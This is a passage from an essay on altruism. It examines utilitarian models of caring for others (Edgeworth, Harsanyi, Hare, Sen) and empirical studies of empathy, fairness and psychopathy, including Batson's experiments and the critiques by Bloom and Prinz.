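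So two people who care fully about each other will bargain like utilitarians, but they won't necessarily share equally. Edgeworth believed that some people have a greater capacity for pleasure than others and should get more because they would make more of it. He warned against too readily applying the maxim that everyone counts for one, and thought that capacity for happiness might earn a person extra votes. His evidence that capacities differ was thin, but the arithmetic is correct. Equal weights do little to protect someone if the person doing the sums thinks they get little pleasure from food.

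### When care is mutual

Edgeworth's formula has Ann count the utility that Ben gets from his own life. But Ben may care about Ann too, and she may care that her troubles upset him. Let u1 and u2 stand for how well Ann's and Ben's own lives go, and U1 and U2 for their total utilities once each has taken the other into account:

U1 = u1 + a·U2

U2 = u2 + b·U1

Here b is the weight that Ben gives Ann. Substituting the second equation into the first gives U1 = u1 + a·u2 + ab·U1, and therefore

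U1 = (u1 + a·u2)/(1 − ab)

At a = b = 0.5, this comes to about 1.33·u1 + 0.67·u2. Ann still counts her own life twice as much as Ben's, so she would divide the food just as before. Only the size of the numbers has changed. Good news for Ann pleases Ben, his pleasure pleases Ann, and so on, with each full round adding ab times as much as the one before. The rounds shrink quickly at a = b = 0.5, but at a = b = 0.9 they multiply Ann's original gain by more than five.

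The rounds die away only if ab is below 1. At exactly 1, every round is as large as the last and the total never settles. Above 1, the rounds grow, but the algebra still produces an answer, which is absurd. With a = b = 2, the denominator is −3, so U1 = −(u1 + 2·u2)/3. Ann's total utility then falls whenever either of their lives improves, so she and her partner would both prefer to be worse off.

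One person's great devotion to another causes no trouble if ab stays below 1. If a father puts a weight of 3 on his toddler and the toddler puts a weight of 0.2 on him, ab is 0.6. Hatred can cause trouble, because if two enemies each put a weight of −1 on the other, ab is 1 again, and each one's happiness makes the other less happy.

Many couples would die for each other and still enjoy ordinary pleasures, so the formula is probably at fault. The simplest repair is to go back to Edgeworth and have Ann count u2 instead of U2. But then she ignores part of what Ben wants. If his greatest wish is for her to recover from an illness, she gives that wish no weight as his. So even when Ann and Ben care about each other, someone has to choose which of Ben's wants go into the formula.

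### Harsanyi's theorem

By the middle of the twentieth century, many economists doubted that it made sense to add up different people's utilities. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi agreed that the old version of the idea, a sum of intuitively measured pleasures, could not withstand the criticisms of Vilfredo Pareto's followers. Abram Bergson had recommended replacing that sum with whatever function of economic and social conditions best expressed one's own ethical values. Harsanyi showed that a few assumptions greatly restrict which functions one can choose.

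He used a newer kind of utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived from choices between gambles. Suppose Ben likes concerts best, staying in least, and dinner somewhere in between. If he is indifferent between a certain dinner and a coin toss between a concert and staying in, then dinner lies exactly halfway. Score staying in as 0 and the concert as 1, and dinner gets 0.5. Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

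- Each person's preferences between gambles are consistent in the way that expected utility theory requires.
- A moral observer, who ranks the same gambles by how good they are overall, is consistent in the same way.
- If every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the observer.

It follows that the observer ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, w1·u1 + w2·u2 and so on. The third premise makes the observer's ranking depend only on individual utilities. The first two require the utility of a gamble, for the observer and everyone else, to be the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, so that a 50% chance of a concert is worth half as much as a certain one. Only a weighted sum meets both requirements. This result is surprising because none of the premises states that utilities should be added.

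The premises don't determine the weights. If the observer's ranking is the same as Ann's, it satisfies all three premises with a weight of 1 for Ann and 0 for everybody else, so Ann could qualify as a moral observer while being completely selfish. Adding the premise that a change is an improvement if somebody prefers it and nobody objects makes every weight positive, but Ben's could still be one millionth of Ann's. Harsanyi argued separately that a moral judge should choose as if they had an equal chance of ending up as anyone. This resembles Smith's changing places, except that chance decides whose place the judge takes, and it gives everyone equal weight because it assumes impartiality. Harsanyi held that whether the weights have an objective basis or express a value judgement depends on how much we know about the individuals concerned.

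The premises also don't give us a way to compare people. The concert scored 1 only because we chose that unit. We could double all of Ben's numbers and halve his weight, and the observer would rank everything as before. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone puts Ann and Ben on a common scale, so we can say whether he gains more from the last unit of food than she loses.

Edgeworth measured pleasure by the smallest increase a person can notice, which he counted as equal for everyone. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng still defends using this measure to compare utility between people. Ng writes in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that many modern economists reject such comparisons, although questions about equality and distribution require them. Just-noticeable steps would at least provide a unit, but someone who notices finer differences would have more steps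 between misery and bliss, and it isn't obvious that their bliss matters more. Edgeworth admitted that he was relying on an axiom he couldn't prove, and added, fairly, that we face the same kind of difficulty when we compare our own pleasures at different times.

Even a common scale might measure the wrong thing. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, doubted that numbers derived from gambles measure well-being. If Ben turns down a risky bet, it may be because the prize would add little to his well-being, or he may just dislike risk.

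Another objection is about fairness. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a kidney, only one is available, and each would benefit equally. If their utilities count equally, giving the kidney to Ann and tossing a coin for it are equally good. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer because it gives Ben a chance. A defender could count Ben's wish for a fair chance as part of his utility, but this is the same move as adding fairness to what J. wanted from his neighbour.

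### Hare on knowing and wanting

The English philosopher R. M. Hare thought he could derive from logic both the weight we give other people's wants and our concern for them. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that anyone who fully understands what others want, and then makes a moral judgement, must adopt those wants as strongly as the others hold them. Hume had denied that understanding alone could make someone adopt a want.

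In one of Hare's examples, a driver wants to park where somebody has left a bicycle. The cyclist would mildly prefer her to leave it alone. If the driver says that she ought to move it, she is, on Hare's account, prescribing that action for every exactly similar case, including the one in which she is the cyclist. The introductory essay *Richard M Hare* makes the same point about promises. I can't say that it is morally wrong for you to break a promise to me but fine for me to break it to you in exactly the same situation with our roles reversed.

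The driver therefore needs to know what it would be like to be the cyclist. Hare claimed that she can't fully represent this without herself coming to want, as strongly as the cyclist does, that the bicycle stay put *if she were in the cyclist's place, with the cyclist's preferences*. Commentators call this claim conditional reflection.

She now has a strong preference for parking and a weak one for leaving the bicycle alone. She weighs them as she would any two of her own preferences, and moves the bicycle. If a hundred people wanted it left where it was, she would have to take on all their preferences, and might have to park elsewhere. The result is a form of utilitarianism in which everyone affected has a weight of 1.

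Conditional reflection seems more plausible for pain than for cravings. It would be odd to know exactly how tomorrow's toothache will feel and not mind. But suppose Ben is sober at breakfast and remembers precisely what a craving is like. If Hare is right, Ben must now want someone to give him a drink if the craving returns, as strongly as he will want it then. He seems to want the opposite. A defender can say that Ben does have the matching preference, but a stronger wish to stay sober outweighs it. That is possible, but if we can always postulate a hidden preference, no example could count against the claim. The defender could instead exclude imprudent preferences, but would then have to say which preferences are imprudent.

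Even if we grant conditional reflection, the driver's new preference concerns only what happens to herself. A torturer may know exactly how much his victim suffers, strongly want never to change places, and carry on. The requirement to prescribe for all similar cases turns this preference into concern for the victim, but Hare accepted that people can escape the requirement by making no moral judgements. So in his argument, recognising what others want leads to adopting it only if the agent is also willing to think morally, and Hume could have agreed with most of that.

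There is a further gap between having the two preferences and weighing them, which the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls the No-Conflict Problem. The driver wants to move the bicycle in the actual case and wants it left alone in an imaginary case where she is the cyclist. These are different cases, so both preferences could be satisfied, and it is unclear why either should give way. Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a solution in 1996, though Rabinowicz later found it not fully satisfactory.

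Zeno Vendler thought there is no gap. When the driver imagines being the cyclist, she imagines the same situation from another point of view, so her preferences do conflict. According to Rabinowicz, this creates another difficulty that may be worse. One worry is that if swapping places doesn't produce a different case, requiring her to prescribe for the swapped case as well adds nothing new.

### Which preferences count

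Hare and Harsanyi both based morality on preferences, so they had to deal with nasty ones. If a thousand spectators each gain 1 unit of utility from watching a guard whip a prisoner, and the prisoner loses 500, the whipping increases total utility.

Harsanyi refused to count the spectators' pleasure. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarians help others out of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards everyone can't oblige us to help one person hurt another. The argument is attractive, but it excludes too much. J. resented his neighbour with good reason, and a woman who wants her burglar sent to prison also wants someone to suffer. To count her preference and discard the spectators', we need some idea of what people deserve, and we can't get that from recognising what the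 spectators want or from caring about them.

Hare did count such preferences, at least in principle. He defended this by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. In everyday life we should follow simple principles, including a firm one against cruelty, and we should add up everybody's preferences only when we reflect carefully. He thought careful reflection would hardly ever favour cruelty in the real world. The Romans, for example, could have entertained themselves with chariot races instead of feeding people to lions. This is probably true, but it means that whipping the prisoner is wrong only because the crowd could have enjoyed itself some other way.

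The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude a much larger class of preferences. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished *personal* preferences, about what one gets oneself, from *external* preferences, about what other people get. In his example, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts these non-swimmers' preference, each swimmer benefits from the non-swimmers' admiration as well as from his or her own wish.

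The equations for mutual care show how this double counting works. Suppose Ben gives Ann a weight of 0.5, she gives him none, and a planner adds up their total utilities. The sum is 1.5·u1 + u2, so Ann counts one and a half times because Ben loves her. If he hated her and gave her a weight of −0.5, she would count for half. An orphan with no friends would do badly under this planner, and a member of a despised minority even worse.

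Dworkin's remedy was to count only personal preferences, because a government must treat everyone with equal concern and respect. He didn't derive this principle of equality from what people want. The remedy also has an odd consequence for the two-part view. If Ann becomes a better person and adopts some of Ben's wants as her own, the planner must ignore her adopted wants. Many wants are also hard to classify. Ben's daughter, for example, wants him sober both for his sake and because she would like a father who comes home.

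Adopting people's wants can be a problem when they want too little. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. People may likewise stop wanting what they can't have without ever deciding to, and Elster called the resulting preferences *adaptive preferences*. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described Jayamma, a woman in southern India who carried bricks at a kiln for years. The men had lighter work, higher pay and a chance of promotion, but Jayamma didn't protest because she took this to be how things were. An agent that adopted her stated wants would leave her carrying bricks.

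But we can't discard every preference that has adapted to circumstances. A man who accepts at forty that he will never play professional football has adapted too, and is probably happier for it. Elster separated the cases by asking whether a person had shaped their wants deliberately or the wants had changed without their awareness. Nussbaum relied on a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as having bodily health and control over their surroundings. On her view, Jayamma is deprived whatever she says. Jayamma's current wants can't supply the standard of autonomy that Elster's test needs or the account of a good human life that Nussbaum's needs.

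The usual reply is that these problems come from counting the wrong wants. Harsanyi distinguished people's *manifest* preferences, which they show in their behaviour, from their *true* preferences, which they would have if they were informed and in a good state of mind for choosing. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) proposed a similar test, in which a desire counts as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. If counting only informed preferences removes the bad cases, the two-part view needs no outside standard.

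The reply works best for adaptive preferences. If Jayamma learned what women earn elsewhere and spent a month in a better job, she might well want one. The reply also helps with some external preferences, since many people who want others to have less hold false beliefs about them. It works worst for malice. A sadist who learns more about his victim's pain may enjoy it more, and neither the facts nor logic would force him to stop. That is why Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences as well as uninformed ones. The test also has a standard of its own, because someone must decide which facts are relevant and which state of mind is a good one. If Jayamma still preferred the kiln after a month in a better job, some people would respect her choice and others would conclude that a month was too short.

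This counts heavily against the rightness reading but doesn't refute the motivation reading, because people might be moved by care for others while taking their ideas of desert and equality from elsewhere.

### Sen's rational fools

Sen (1977) questioned in *Rational Fools* whether caring about others is a single thing. He started with Edgeworth's claim that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Sen thought that adding sympathy to the model, as Edgeworth himself had done, only partly corrected this claim.

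Sen used *sympathy* to mean concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare, such as feeling sick at the knowledge that someone is being tortured. He called it *commitment* if the knowledge doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Sen thought that acting on sympathy is egoistic in an important sense, because other people's pleasure pleases you and their pain pains you, so you benefit from helping them.

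In one of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy gets annoyed, the second asks which apple he would have picked. The first says he would of course have taken the small one, so the second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, he would have no reason to complain, because his friend's pleasure would have made up for getting the smaller apple. His annoyance suggests that he would have been following a rule of good manners, even though this would leave him worse off, and that he expected the same from his friend.

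Mark Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, explains that Sen first defined commitment as choosing an act that one believes will yield less personal welfare than an available alternative. This leaves out someone who does her duty and happens to enjoy it. Sen therefore added a wider definition, which also counts a choice as commitment if the person would have made it even without expecting it to be best for her own welfare. Peacock concludes that the reason for a choice distinguishes commitment from sympathy, whatever effect the person expects on her welfare. He adds that sympathy in Sen's sense can be a feeling that leads to no action, as when Ann is glad to hear that someone else has helped Ben.

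Edgeworth's formula can describe either motive, depending on what U means. If U is Ann's own welfare, a measures how much happier she becomes when Ben does well. If U is whatever she is trying to achieve, a measures how much his welfare matters to her, whether or not it makes her happier. One way to tell these apart is to offer Ann a pill that would make her believe, falsely, that Ben is sober and happy. The pill would work as well as helping him, and faster, if she wants the warm feeling, but it would not achieve her goal if she wants Ben to do well.

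Adoption concerns goals and need not involve feeling. This makes it closer to a form of altruism Sen later described, in which the other person's well-being "remains a separate concern" (quoted in Peacock). Peacock classes this form of altruism with commitment. A defender of the view can therefore accept Sen's criticism of sympathy and reply that adoption never meant sympathy in his sense.

Sen's other cases of commitment are harder for the defender to explain. Sen placed many commitments between egoism and universal morality, such as loyalty to a class or community. Someone may refuse to cross a picket line when nobody would notice and the strike is already lost, or keep a promise to a dead friend, who no longer wants anything. We could add terms for solidarity and promises to the formula, but with enough terms it would fit any behaviour and would no longer be a claim about recognising and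 adopting what others want.

*Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes Sen's complaint that economists used a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests and welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done, and describe what they actually do. Someone with no use for these distinctions, he wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". He proposed metarankings, or rankings of whole sets of preferences, which could record a higher-order desire such as Ben's wish not to want the drink. Ann would need to know about this wish before deciding what to adopt, and she couldn't learn it just by watching what he drinks.

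## From 1981: Experiments on empathy and helping, and the case against empathy

If people help only to relieve the discomfort that sympathy in Sen's sense causes them, they should be just as happy to walk away when leaving would end the discomfort. The psychologist Daniel Batson spent much of his career testing whether they are. His *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that people who feel concern for someone in need want to help for that person's sake. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) contrasts this hypothesis with La Rochefoucauld's opinion that even the most disinterested love is a bargain from which self-love expects to profit.

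Batson used "empathy" to mean sympathy. He measured it by asking people how compassionate, tender or softhearted they felt, and In-Mind's *Altruism* describes it as feeling for another person, not feeling as that person does. Critics of empathy usually mean shared feeling, so their arguments don't always concern what Batson studied.

### Trading places with Elaine

In 1981 Batson and four colleagues asked 44 women, all psychology students, to watch another student, Elaine, on what they believed was closed-circuit television. Elaine, who was acting on videotape, appeared to receive electric shocks at random intervals while doing a memory task. After two of the ten planned trials she appeared to be in distress, and she explained that a horse had thrown her onto an electric fence when she was a child. The experimenter then asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

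Half of the students had agreed to watch only two trials, so they could refuse to take the shocks and leave. The other half expected to watch all ten. The researchers assumed that people feel more concern for someone like themselves, so they varied concern by showing each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her answers closely matched the student's own in half of the cases and differed in the rest. The table shows the share of each group who volunteered to take the shocks.

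| | Free to leave after two trials | Had to watch all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Someone who only wanted to stop feeling bad would take Elaine's shocks if she otherwise had to keep watching, but would leave if she could. The women who had little in common with Elaine roughly followed this pattern. Those who resembled her mostly volunteered to take the shocks even when they were free to go. Leaving would have spared them both the shocks and the sight of her suffering, but it would not have helped Elaine. Batson's group concluded that these women wanted her suffering to end, not just their own discomfort.

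Each group had only 11 women, so 18% is two people and 91% is ten. Similarity might also affect helping in ways other than raising concern. The researchers therefore ran a second version with 48 women and a placebo. They told some women that the pill would make them feel warm and sensitive, and others that it would make them uneasy. A woman who attributed her warm feelings to the pill would conclude that her reaction to Elaine was mostly distress, while one who attributed her unease to it would conclude that she felt mostly concern. Among women who were free to leave, 33% of those who thought they felt distress took the shocks, compared with 83% of those who thought they felt concern.

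People who left the room could still picture Elaine afterwards, so two later experiments made it easy to escape the thought of a victim as well as the sight. People who felt concern still helped more. Batson also tested whether people helped to avoid guilt, shame or disapproval, to cheer themselves up, or to share the victim's relief, and rejected each explanation. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) called the combined support for the hypothesis impressive, though they thought people help from several kinds of motive.

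### Helping someone who feels like part of oneself

Robert Cialdini, who had defended selfish explanations of helping, objected that Batson had ruled out these explanations one at a time, in different situations. A helper might want to relieve sadness in one experiment and avoid guilt in another. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues proposed that people help because they feel "oneness" with the other person, meaning that they see part of themselves in that person.

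In their first study, 90 students each thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and imagined that this person's landlord had just evicted them. The students chose how much help they would give, from none, to an apartment guide, to a rent-free home. They also rated their concern, distress and sadness. To measure oneness, the researchers asked them to pick which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best represented the relationship, and to say how readily they would use "we" for themselves and that person.

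Students who felt more concern offered more help (a correlation of 0.45), but oneness predicted help much better (0.76). Oneness explained 30% of the variation in helping beyond what concern explained, while concern added less than half a per cent to what oneness explained. Cialdini and colleagues found the same pattern when students imagined that the person had died and left two children, or only needed to find a phone. It held even among students who had thought of a near stranger.

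The statistical results are clearer than their interpretation. A student who picks heavily overlapping circles for her brother may only be reporting that they are close, and people do more for those they are close to. The students also only imagined helping, and they rated their concern after deciding how much help to give. The researchers fairly replied that their method had reproduced Batson's usual findings before they added oneness to the analysis.

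Even if oneness causes people to help, the help is not obviously selfish. Cialdini and colleagues accepted that people who feel merged don't confuse their bodies or circumstances, and they called such help "nonaltruistic" because they thought that merging blurs the distinction between selfish and selfless. The student knows that her brother is the one who needs a bed. If she wants him to have one, she has adopted his want, whether or not she thinks of him as part of herself. The researchers also pointed out that kinship and similarity are signs of shared genes, but that could explain only why such a motive evolved. Merging is a rival to pure altruism as an explanation of helping, but on the two-part view it may just be one way that people come to adopt what others want.

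Batson and his colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Is Empathy-Induced Helping Due to Self-Other Merging* (1997), which reported two experiments. Students heard about a young woman in need who attended either their own university or a rival one. Half tried to imagine her feelings and half tried to stay objective. Those who imagined her feelings helped more, and the measures of merging didn't account for the difference. Cialdini's side answered in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping* that Batson had not measured the alternatives properly, and that concern alone produces superficial help at best.

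Taking Elaine's shocks was not superficial help. But the 1981 experiment didn't measure oneness, and the questionnaire showing participants that Elaine shared their values might have increased it. The results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that people helped simply to escape discomfort, but only weak evidence against merging.

### Sheri Summers and the waiting list

In 1995 Batson, Klein, Highberger and Shaw tested whether concern can make people treat others unfairly. They told 60 students about a charity that tried to improve the lives of gravely ill children, and played them an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old on its waiting list. They asked half the students to imagine how Sheri felt and the other half to listen objectively. Each student could then move her into a group that would get help immediately. The students knew that this would leave other children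 waiting longer, including some who needed help more or had less time to live.

Of the students who had listened objectively, 33% moved Sheri up. Of those who had imagined her feelings, 73% did.

The students understood and adopted what Sheri wanted, and they acted on it. But they gave too little weight to the children ahead of her, who wanted help just as much and whose interviews the students hadn't heard. The sympathetic helper in Barbara Herman's example overlooks the museum's visitors in the same way. We could say that each child's wants should count in proportion to need, but caring about Sheri didn't lead most of these students to weigh them that way.

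In another experiment in the same paper, students assigned one of two workers to a pleasant task and the other to an unpleasant one. Students who felt concern for one worker were more likely to favour that worker, but those who did so agreed with the other students that this was less fair and less moral. This supports Batson's view that justice and concern are separate motives that can conflict.

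Recent studies mostly find that concern can outweigh fairness. Wang (2025), in *The Altruism Prioritization Engine*, had 111 Chinese children aged 10 to 12 divide resources with another child. Children whom Wang had led to feel concern were more likely to accept offers that left them with less than the other child, and more likely to reject offers that left them with more. *Social value orientation modulates fairness decision-making in empathic contexts* (2026) also reports that empathy made participants more willing to accept unfair offers. But these participants were generous with something of their own, while Sheri's supporters gave up other children's places.

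*Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes* (2026) suggests that concern can also change people's judgments of fairness. When its 27 participants felt concern for someone who had divided a sum 90–10, they felt less outrage and rated the division's fairness at 2.16 on average, against 1.15 without concern. They still thought it unfair, and the sample is very small. In the 1995 experiment, people knowingly acted unfairly. If concern also weakens people's sense of unfairness, their unfair behaviour will be harder to correct.

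Nurses face similar choices every day. Summer Meranius, Holmström and colleagues (2020), in *Paradoxes of person‐centred care*, list unfairness due to empathy as a possible drawback of care built around each patient, since some patients may get more attention than others. They say they relied partly on theoretical reasoning because few researchers have studied the drawbacks directly.

### Prinz and Bloom against empathy

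The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in two 2011 papers that morality doesn't need empathy and would often do better without it. We can condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone it hurts, and anger or guilt is often a stronger motive to act than shared feeling. The psychologist Paul Bloom expanded this criticism in *Against Empathy* (2016), where he compared empathy to a spotlight that shows a few people vividly and leaves everyone else in the dark.

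Both criticise empathy for being partial, which Hume had already noticed. *Your pain is not mine*, a critique of empathy in medicine, describes a "similarity bias" towards people who resemble us or are dear to us. A doctor with this bias might understand one patient's fear well and hardly notice another's.

Empathy also does not reliably increase with the number of people in need. According to Decety (2021), people are less likely to feel it for members of a group than for one identifiable victim. *Why Don't People Help Others More?* describes the best-known demonstration, in which researchers paid people five dollars for taking part in a study, then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some read that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. Others saw a photograph of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl. Those who saw Rokia's photograph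 gave an average of $2.38, compared with $1.14 from those who read about the millions.

Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated this experiment in 2023 with about a thousand people and found no difference between one victim and many. An earlier meta-analysis had found only a very small effect. Bloom's argument doesn't rely heavily on the experiment, because it requires only that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. Nobody has shown that people feel three million times as much for three million children as for one.

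The third complaint is that empathy is easy to manipulate. Prinz cited mock trials in which jurors recommended harsher sentences if the victim looked sad and lighter ones if the defendant did. Bloom discussed a Massachusetts programme that let prisoners out on temporary leave. Willie Horton, a prisoner who had absconded from it, raped a woman and attacked her fiancé in 1987, and the case became a political scandal. Bloom argued that the programme might have prevented more crimes than it caused. But we can picture Horton's victims and empathise with them, which we can't do for the unknown people the programme may have spared.

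Bloom wanted to replace empathy with "rational compassion", which means caring about people without sharing their feelings and using reason to decide how to help. In one of his examples, he comforts a child who is crying because a barking dog frightened her. He cares about her without being afraid himself.

Bloom's example fits the two-part view. He recognises that the child wants to get away from the dog and adopts that want, and he would help her less if he were frightened too. *The psychology of altruism*, from the British Psychological Society, likewise argues that the most direct cause of altruism is caring about another's welfare, and that empathy works only indirectly, by encouraging such care. So if Prinz and Bloom are right about shared feeling, that would not undermine the two-part view, because the view does not require shared feeling.

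However, the evidence about Sheri creates a problem for both Bloom and the two-part view. Bloom used the waiting-list experiment against empathy, but Batson was measuring compassion and tenderness, which are close to what Bloom recommends. Replacing shared feeling with compassion would not have kept the other children from losing their places. That would take the reasoning in Bloom's "rational" compassion, which has to settle whom to include and how much each of them counts. Reasoning doesn't always lead people to care about more people, either. As the British Psychological Society article points out, some moral beliefs encourage people to care about some and be indifferent or hostile to others, and terrorism is one result.

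### Slote, and choosing whom to feel for

The philosopher Michael Slote based a theory of right and wrong on empathy, including its partiality. In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), he proposed that an action is wrong if it reflects a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. Most of us think it is worse to ignore a child drowning in front of us than not to send money that would save a distant one. Slote observed that we also feel more empathy for the child in front of us, and argued that the two are connected.

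Slote made a similar point about miners trapped underground. A company might have enough money to rescue them or to install equipment that would save more lives in future, but not both. An executive who calmly left the miners to die and ordered the equipment would strike many people as heartless. Slote took this reaction as evidence about what is right, whereas Bloom would presumably say that the executive was right and the reaction mistaken.

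Slote's argument works for the miners, but it doesn't justify moving Sheri up the list. The children ahead of her were ill at the same time as she was, and the students could see none of them. The main difference was that the researchers had recorded an interview with Sheri. Slote could answer that fully developed empathy would extend to the others, and he could give the same answer about racial bias in empathy. But then we need to know what fully developed empathy is, and if we define it as responding to everyone who matters, we have assumed the answer. Smith's impartial spectator had the same problem.

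Another reply to Bloom is that people often choose whether to empathise. They may avoid it because suffering is unpleasant, because helping costs money or because they are competing with the person in need. They may seek it out because they want company or a good reputation. Daryl Cameron and his colleagues repeatedly let people choose between describing a stranger objectively and trying to feel what the stranger felt. Over 11 studies with about 1,200 participants, people tended to avoid empathy, mainly because they found it hard work. They chose it more often after researchers told them they were good at it. Cameron told the Templeton Foundation that he hoped to find the strongest increases in people who believe they are good at empathy and want to feel it for a particular person.

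People's insensitivity to the number of victims may also be partly a choice. In a 2011 study by Cameron and Keith Payne, people felt less compassion for eight suffering children than for one, but only if they expected to be asked for money. They seem to have suppressed their compassion because they expected helping eight children to cost more.

So people have some control over whom they empathise with. But this doesn't fully answer Bloom, because they still have to decide where to direct their empathy. If people tend to avoid empathising when helping would demand a lot of them, their choices will often make empathy more partial. A person who deliberately listens to the children further up Sheri's list is already trying to be fair.

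### How the early results have held up

Most of the experiments after Elaine tried to raise concern by telling participants to imagine another person's feelings, and compared them with participants told to stay objective. A meta-analysis has since found that, compared with giving no instructions, telling people to stay objective reduces concern, but telling them to imagine the other person's feelings doesn't reliably increase it. So in the waiting-list experiment, the imagining group may have reacted much as people normally would, and the instructions to stay objective may have made the other group fairer. If so, partiality is closer to the default than the original comparison suggests.

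Attempts to increase helping by raising concern have had mixed results. In a preregistered replication of an early experiment, with 280 undergraduates, people who felt more concern helped more, but instructions to imagine the other person's feelings had no significant effect on helping. In another experiment, 474 people split ten euros with a stranger, either equally or 8–2 in their own favour. The researchers made them feel more for the stranger, but this didn't change how they split the money. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* reports three experiments, with 1,188 participants in total, in which raising empathy had no effect on how well people learned to earn rewards for someone in need.

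People who care more do tend to help more, but it is less certain that caring makes them help. Both might come from another trait, such as a habit of taking other people seriously. The null results don't refute the 1981 experiment, which used similarity instead of instructions to evoke empathy and asked for a much bigger sacrifice. A few minutes of imagining may also be too weak to show what lasting concern does. But the 1981 experiment had only 11 women in each group, so it can't outweigh several larger ones, and the motivation reading of the two-part view now has less experimental support than it seemed to have in 1991.

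Researchers have also studied lasting concern in unusually generous people. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 65 people who had donated organs to strangers, 119 effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their donations) and 176 members of the general public. The organ donors scored higher than the public on concern for others, and the effective altruists did better on reasoning tests.

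Both groups were more willing than the public to put distant strangers first when that did more good, and both chose effective charities more often. In all three groups, people with higher empathy scores cared more impartially about others. Higher overall empathy scores were never associated with significantly less generosity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that empathy generally narrows people's concern. Among effective altruists and the public, however, people with higher reasoning scores gave away a smaller share of their income. Law and colleagues suggest that good reasoners may think more about what else they could do with the money.

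These are correlations, and they don't quite contradict Bloom. The overall empathy score combined concern for others, the ability to identify and describe one's own feelings, and a low level of psychopathic traits. None of these is shared feeling, so Bloom could say the donors had plenty of compassion.

The effective altruists were worse than the public at identifying emotions in written statements, yet they reported giving away 15.5% of their income. They would probably be poor judges of what a friend wants for her birthday, but people don't need to be good at reading emotions to know that a stranger's child doesn't want malaria.

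## From 1995: Psychopathy, autism and machines without feelings

The effective altruists who read emotions poorly but gave generously suggest that recognition and care don't always go together in ordinary people. Philosophers have looked for people who almost entirely lack one or the other, because they might show whether a moral agent needs both. They usually cite psychopaths, who they say understand what others want but don't care. They have also drawn lessons from autism, often on the mostly mistaken assumption that autistic people lack empathy. A machine raises another possibility, since it might model what people want and pursue it while feeling nothing.

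### What psychopaths know

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and a lack of remorse. Researchers usually measure it with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist. An assessor scores a person from 0 to 2 on each of 20 traits, and in the United States a total of 30 is the usual threshold for calling someone a psychopath.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths understand how moral rules differ from other rules. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, his participants were psychiatric patients legally classified as having Psychopathic Disorder. He compared ten who scored high on the psychopathy checklist with ten who scored low.

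Blair borrowed a task that psychologists had designed for children. The participant hears about a child who breaks a rule at school, and says whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three think talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but hitting someone or pulling their hair is still wrong.

The psychopathic patients mostly failed to draw this distinction. They tended to say that hitting and talking in class would both be wrong whatever the teacher said, though Blair had expected them to treat hitting as no worse than talking. They were also less likely to mention the victim when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair thought that most people learn to see harm as a special kind of wrong because a victim's distress upsets them, and that psychopaths lack this reaction. But patients who hoped for release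 had a reason to condemn everything, and Blair himself suggested that they wanted to show their treatment was working.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed this incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and a group of people outside prison. They told participants in advance how many of the listed acts were moral violations, so nobody could do well by condemning them all. A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how accurately he sorted the acts, though IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong. This null result doesn't prove that psychopaths have no deficit, but it is much more persuasive than Blair's result from 20 patients.

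The task in both studies tests whether someone knows which rules a teacher can suspend. It doesn't measure whether they recognise what other people want, which is the kind of recognition that matters for the two-part view. A con man who knows exactly what his victim is hoping for might fail the task, and someone who is very bad at reading people might pass it.

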